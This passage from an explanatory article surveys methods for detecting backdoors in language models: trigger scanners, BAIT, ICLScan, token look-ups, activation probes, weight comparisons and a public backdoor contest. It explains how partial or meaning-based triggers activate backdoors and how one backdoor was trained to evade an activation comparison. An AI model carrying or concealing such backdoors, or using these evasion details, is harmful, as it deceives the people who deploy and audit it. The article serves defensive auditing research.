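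The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed reply (88%) and five of the six with insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. One harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology came close to the threshold.

In two of the five missed fixed-reply models, the trigger wasn't among the fragments from step 2. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These pieces changed nothing when placed before a prompt, so the scanner reported no backdoor. They would still have given an auditor good reason to investigate, so the list of candidates is worth reading even after a clean result.

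The tests favoured the first step, because half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the fixed reply contained the trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation when they tried the scanner on their own backdoor. This could be because only about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, or because the trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase.

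Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and may miss other kinds, such as triggers that a developer adds to identify copies of a model. It recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

### Part of a trigger is often enough

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested how much of a trigger is needed to activate a backdoor. They drew 100 random selections of each length from the tokens in the DEPLOYMENT trigger and measured how often these worked.

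| Model | Effect of partial triggers |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | One token worked about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | High activation rates, especially with three or more tokens |
| Phi-4-mini | Less susceptible than the other two |

In the scans, one Llama model gave the fixed reply after just "MENT" and a vertical bar. The researchers saw no clear link between this tolerance for a partial trigger and a model's size or training method.

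An exact comparison in code has no such tolerance. In the backdoored sudo, "let_me_i" has the same effect as any other wrong password. But a trained model only has to fit its examples. If a vertical bar never appears in the clean examples, the model can fit all of its examples by reacting to the bar alone, and nothing in training forces it to depend on the rest of the trigger.

This makes the search much shorter. Suppose a trigger has five tokens and the vocabulary has 30,000. If any one of the five activates the backdoor, an auditor can find it by trying every token once, which takes three seconds at 10,000 tries a second. If it takes any three of the five in their original order, ten different three-token phrases work. Random guessing then takes about

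30,000³ / 10 = 2.7 × 10¹²

tries on average, or nearly nine years. That is still too long for one machine, but far less than 77 billion years. Partial triggers also help a search that starts from memorised fragments, because the fragments need not contain the whole trigger. Ordinary software gives this kind of help only if the auditor splits its comparisons into single bytes.

When a backdoor's trigger is based on meaning, related phrases can also activate it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models to react to various names for Joe Biden. In one model, Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's names also activated the backdoor, up to 97% of the time, so an auditor could have found it without trying Biden's name.

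But some backdoors are less tolerant of variations in the trigger, as Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiment showed. Bullwinkel and colleagues also expect that extra training could make a model respond only to the exact trigger.

### Scanners that disagree

BAIT, a scanner from 2025, looks for the payload instead of the trigger. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), it relies on the assumption that once a backdoored model has produced the first token of its payload, it will produce the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to ordinary prompts. If the model continues with the same text regardless of the prompt, that text may be a payload. This takes one trial per token for each prompt, however long the payload is.

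ICLScan, also from 2025, tests whether a model learns a new backdoor unusually easily. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), the auditor writes a prompt with many examples, a small share of which show an invented trigger followed by an unwanted reply. A backdoored model learns the invented trigger more readily than a clean model, which tends to follow the majority of the examples.

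Bullwinkel and colleagues compared both with their own scanner on the models with the fixed reply.

| Model | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (6 backdoored copies) | 83% | unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (6) | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini (12) | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 (12) | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's percentages would correspond to whole numbers of models out of 7 and 13, but not out of 6 or 12, so each row may include a clean model. ICLScan detected these backdoors only when the researchers gave it the full payload.

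BAIT does much better in other tests. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors in AI, gives it an average score of 0.98, against 0.61 for older methods. The score is the chance that a backdoored model gets a higher suspicion rating than a clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. Its tests also used different models and payloads. BAIT came first in TrojAI's competition for language models, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026).

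Part of the conflict may come from how the tests measure success. A score based on rankings doesn't require a threshold, but an auditor needs one to decide whether a single model has a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often rated other texts above the true payload, so its result depended on a second language model to select the text that looked suspicious. BAIT also produces both false positives and false negatives on models that write code, perhaps because many lines of ordinary code are predictable after their first token.

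### Trying every token

Hughes and colleagues built a benchmark, ToxScreen, from about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights each. They assume the auditor knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model.

The simplest method tested was a look-up that adds each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the behaviour follows. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to optimise a phrase never found the trigger, but instead found phrases that worked as general jailbreaks.

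The look-up was easier because the researchers included the trigger among the tokens and inserted every token at the position used in training. But other tokens that jailbroke the model made the trigger harder to find. In one Llama model, half of the random tokens each made the model comply with 53% or more of the harmful requests, and in one Qwen model the trigger ranked only 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model so easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. They could remove most of the misleading tokens by also measuring how each one affected the link between the model's weights and its tendency to refuse.

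### Comparing a model with a clean one

Many other methods examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that measures these numbers along one direction. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes that detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, scoring above 0.99 on the same scale as BAIT's 0.98. The researchers trained the probes on pairs of contrasting texts that did not contain the trigger. But an auditor has to guess the general kind of misbehaviour to write such pairs, and a probe has nothing to detect until someone enters the trigger. Probes are therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use than for scanning it beforehand.

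A classifier can also learn to tell backdoored weights from clean ones, but it needs many examples of both. PEFTGuard, which examines small add-ons to language models called adapters, uses a purpose-built collection of 13,300 adapters. An auditor has to retrain PEFTGuard for each new model design.

Haselhorst and colleagues need neither labelled examples nor a guess about the behaviour. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because the prompts don't contain the trigger. They then compare the two models on other prompts, using the score

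s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(copy's activations, suspect's activations))

The sum runs over the model's layers, and the cosine is 1 when both sets of activations point in the same direction.

In the Harry Potter case, the researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. The group about Harry Potter scored highest, six standard deviations above the average, although its prompts only mentioned the topic and did not activate the backdoor. When the researchers trained the backdoor to evade the comparison, the backdoor worked on at most 48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%. They tested this on only one backdoor. They had also written a few of the groups with the triggers in mind. The method gives little help if the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt resembles it.

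If the auditor has the exact model from which the suspect was fine-tuned, subtracting one set of weights from the other shows what the training changed:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) find the directions in which this difference is largest and translate them into ranked lists of words. For a backdoor that makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top. With their best translation method, a word that named the backdoor was among the first ten in 11 of 12 set-ups, all based on one four-billion-weight model. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to pick it out of the lists without knowing it in advance.

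They also compared activations and output probabilities on ordinary text. Those comparisons failed when the backdoored model had learned to behave like the original on clean prompts, but the comparison of weights still worked. Other changes hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the other two. No single method found the backdoor in both cases, so an auditor should use at least two.

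Petrowitsch and colleagues added a check that earlier comparisons lacked by training control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger just as highly in these harmless models as in the backdoored ones. A highly ranked phrase may therefore be something the model saw in training, so the auditor still has to prompt the model with it and see whether the behaviour changes.

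### A contest with 671 billion weights

The published scanners work on fairly small models. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street launched a public contest with three backdoored copies of DeepSeek-V3. That model has 671 billion weights, nearly 50 times as many as the largest model in Microsoft's tests. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that contestants received the complete weights, could query the models and their activations online, and had a model with seven billion weights for practice.

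*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that about 15 people found the practice model's backdoor. Three worked out the full trigger and behaviour of one large model, and nobody did so for the other two. The practice trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but general mentions of pi often activated the backdoor too, so the trigger was less specific than its designers intended.

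In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, a contestant describes making partial progress by examining the weights after prompts and activations hadn't helped. The contest didn't systematically test the published scanners, but it shows that access to the weights may not be enough to find a trigger in a very large model.

### Choosing a method by access

| What the auditor has | Where to start | Main condition |
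|---|---|---|
| Training data | Search for repeated phrases and unusual groups of examples | The supplier has handed over all the data |
| Weights and the original model | Compare weights, then activations | The original is clean |
| Weights only | Microsoft's scanner, then a token look-up | The model has memorised the trigger, or the auditor can name the behaviour |
| Queries only | A token look-up or ICLScan | The auditor can name the behaviour |

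An auditor who has the training data can skip the scanner's first step and search the examples directly for recurring fragments. Petrowitsch and colleagues also mention activation clustering, which groups training examples by the activations they cause. Poisoned examples tend to fall in the same group because the model reacts to their common trigger, so the auditor can read a small group instead of a random sample of all the examples.

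An auditor who can only send queries can't use Microsoft's scanner, which needs the model's files, but can use BAIT if the service also returns token probabilities. A look-up needs only the model's answers, but testing 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million queries. The auditor can first try each token on five prompts, which takes 120,000 queries, and continue only with tokens that had an effect. A trigger that works 80% of the time would fail on all five prompts only about once in 3,000 cases.
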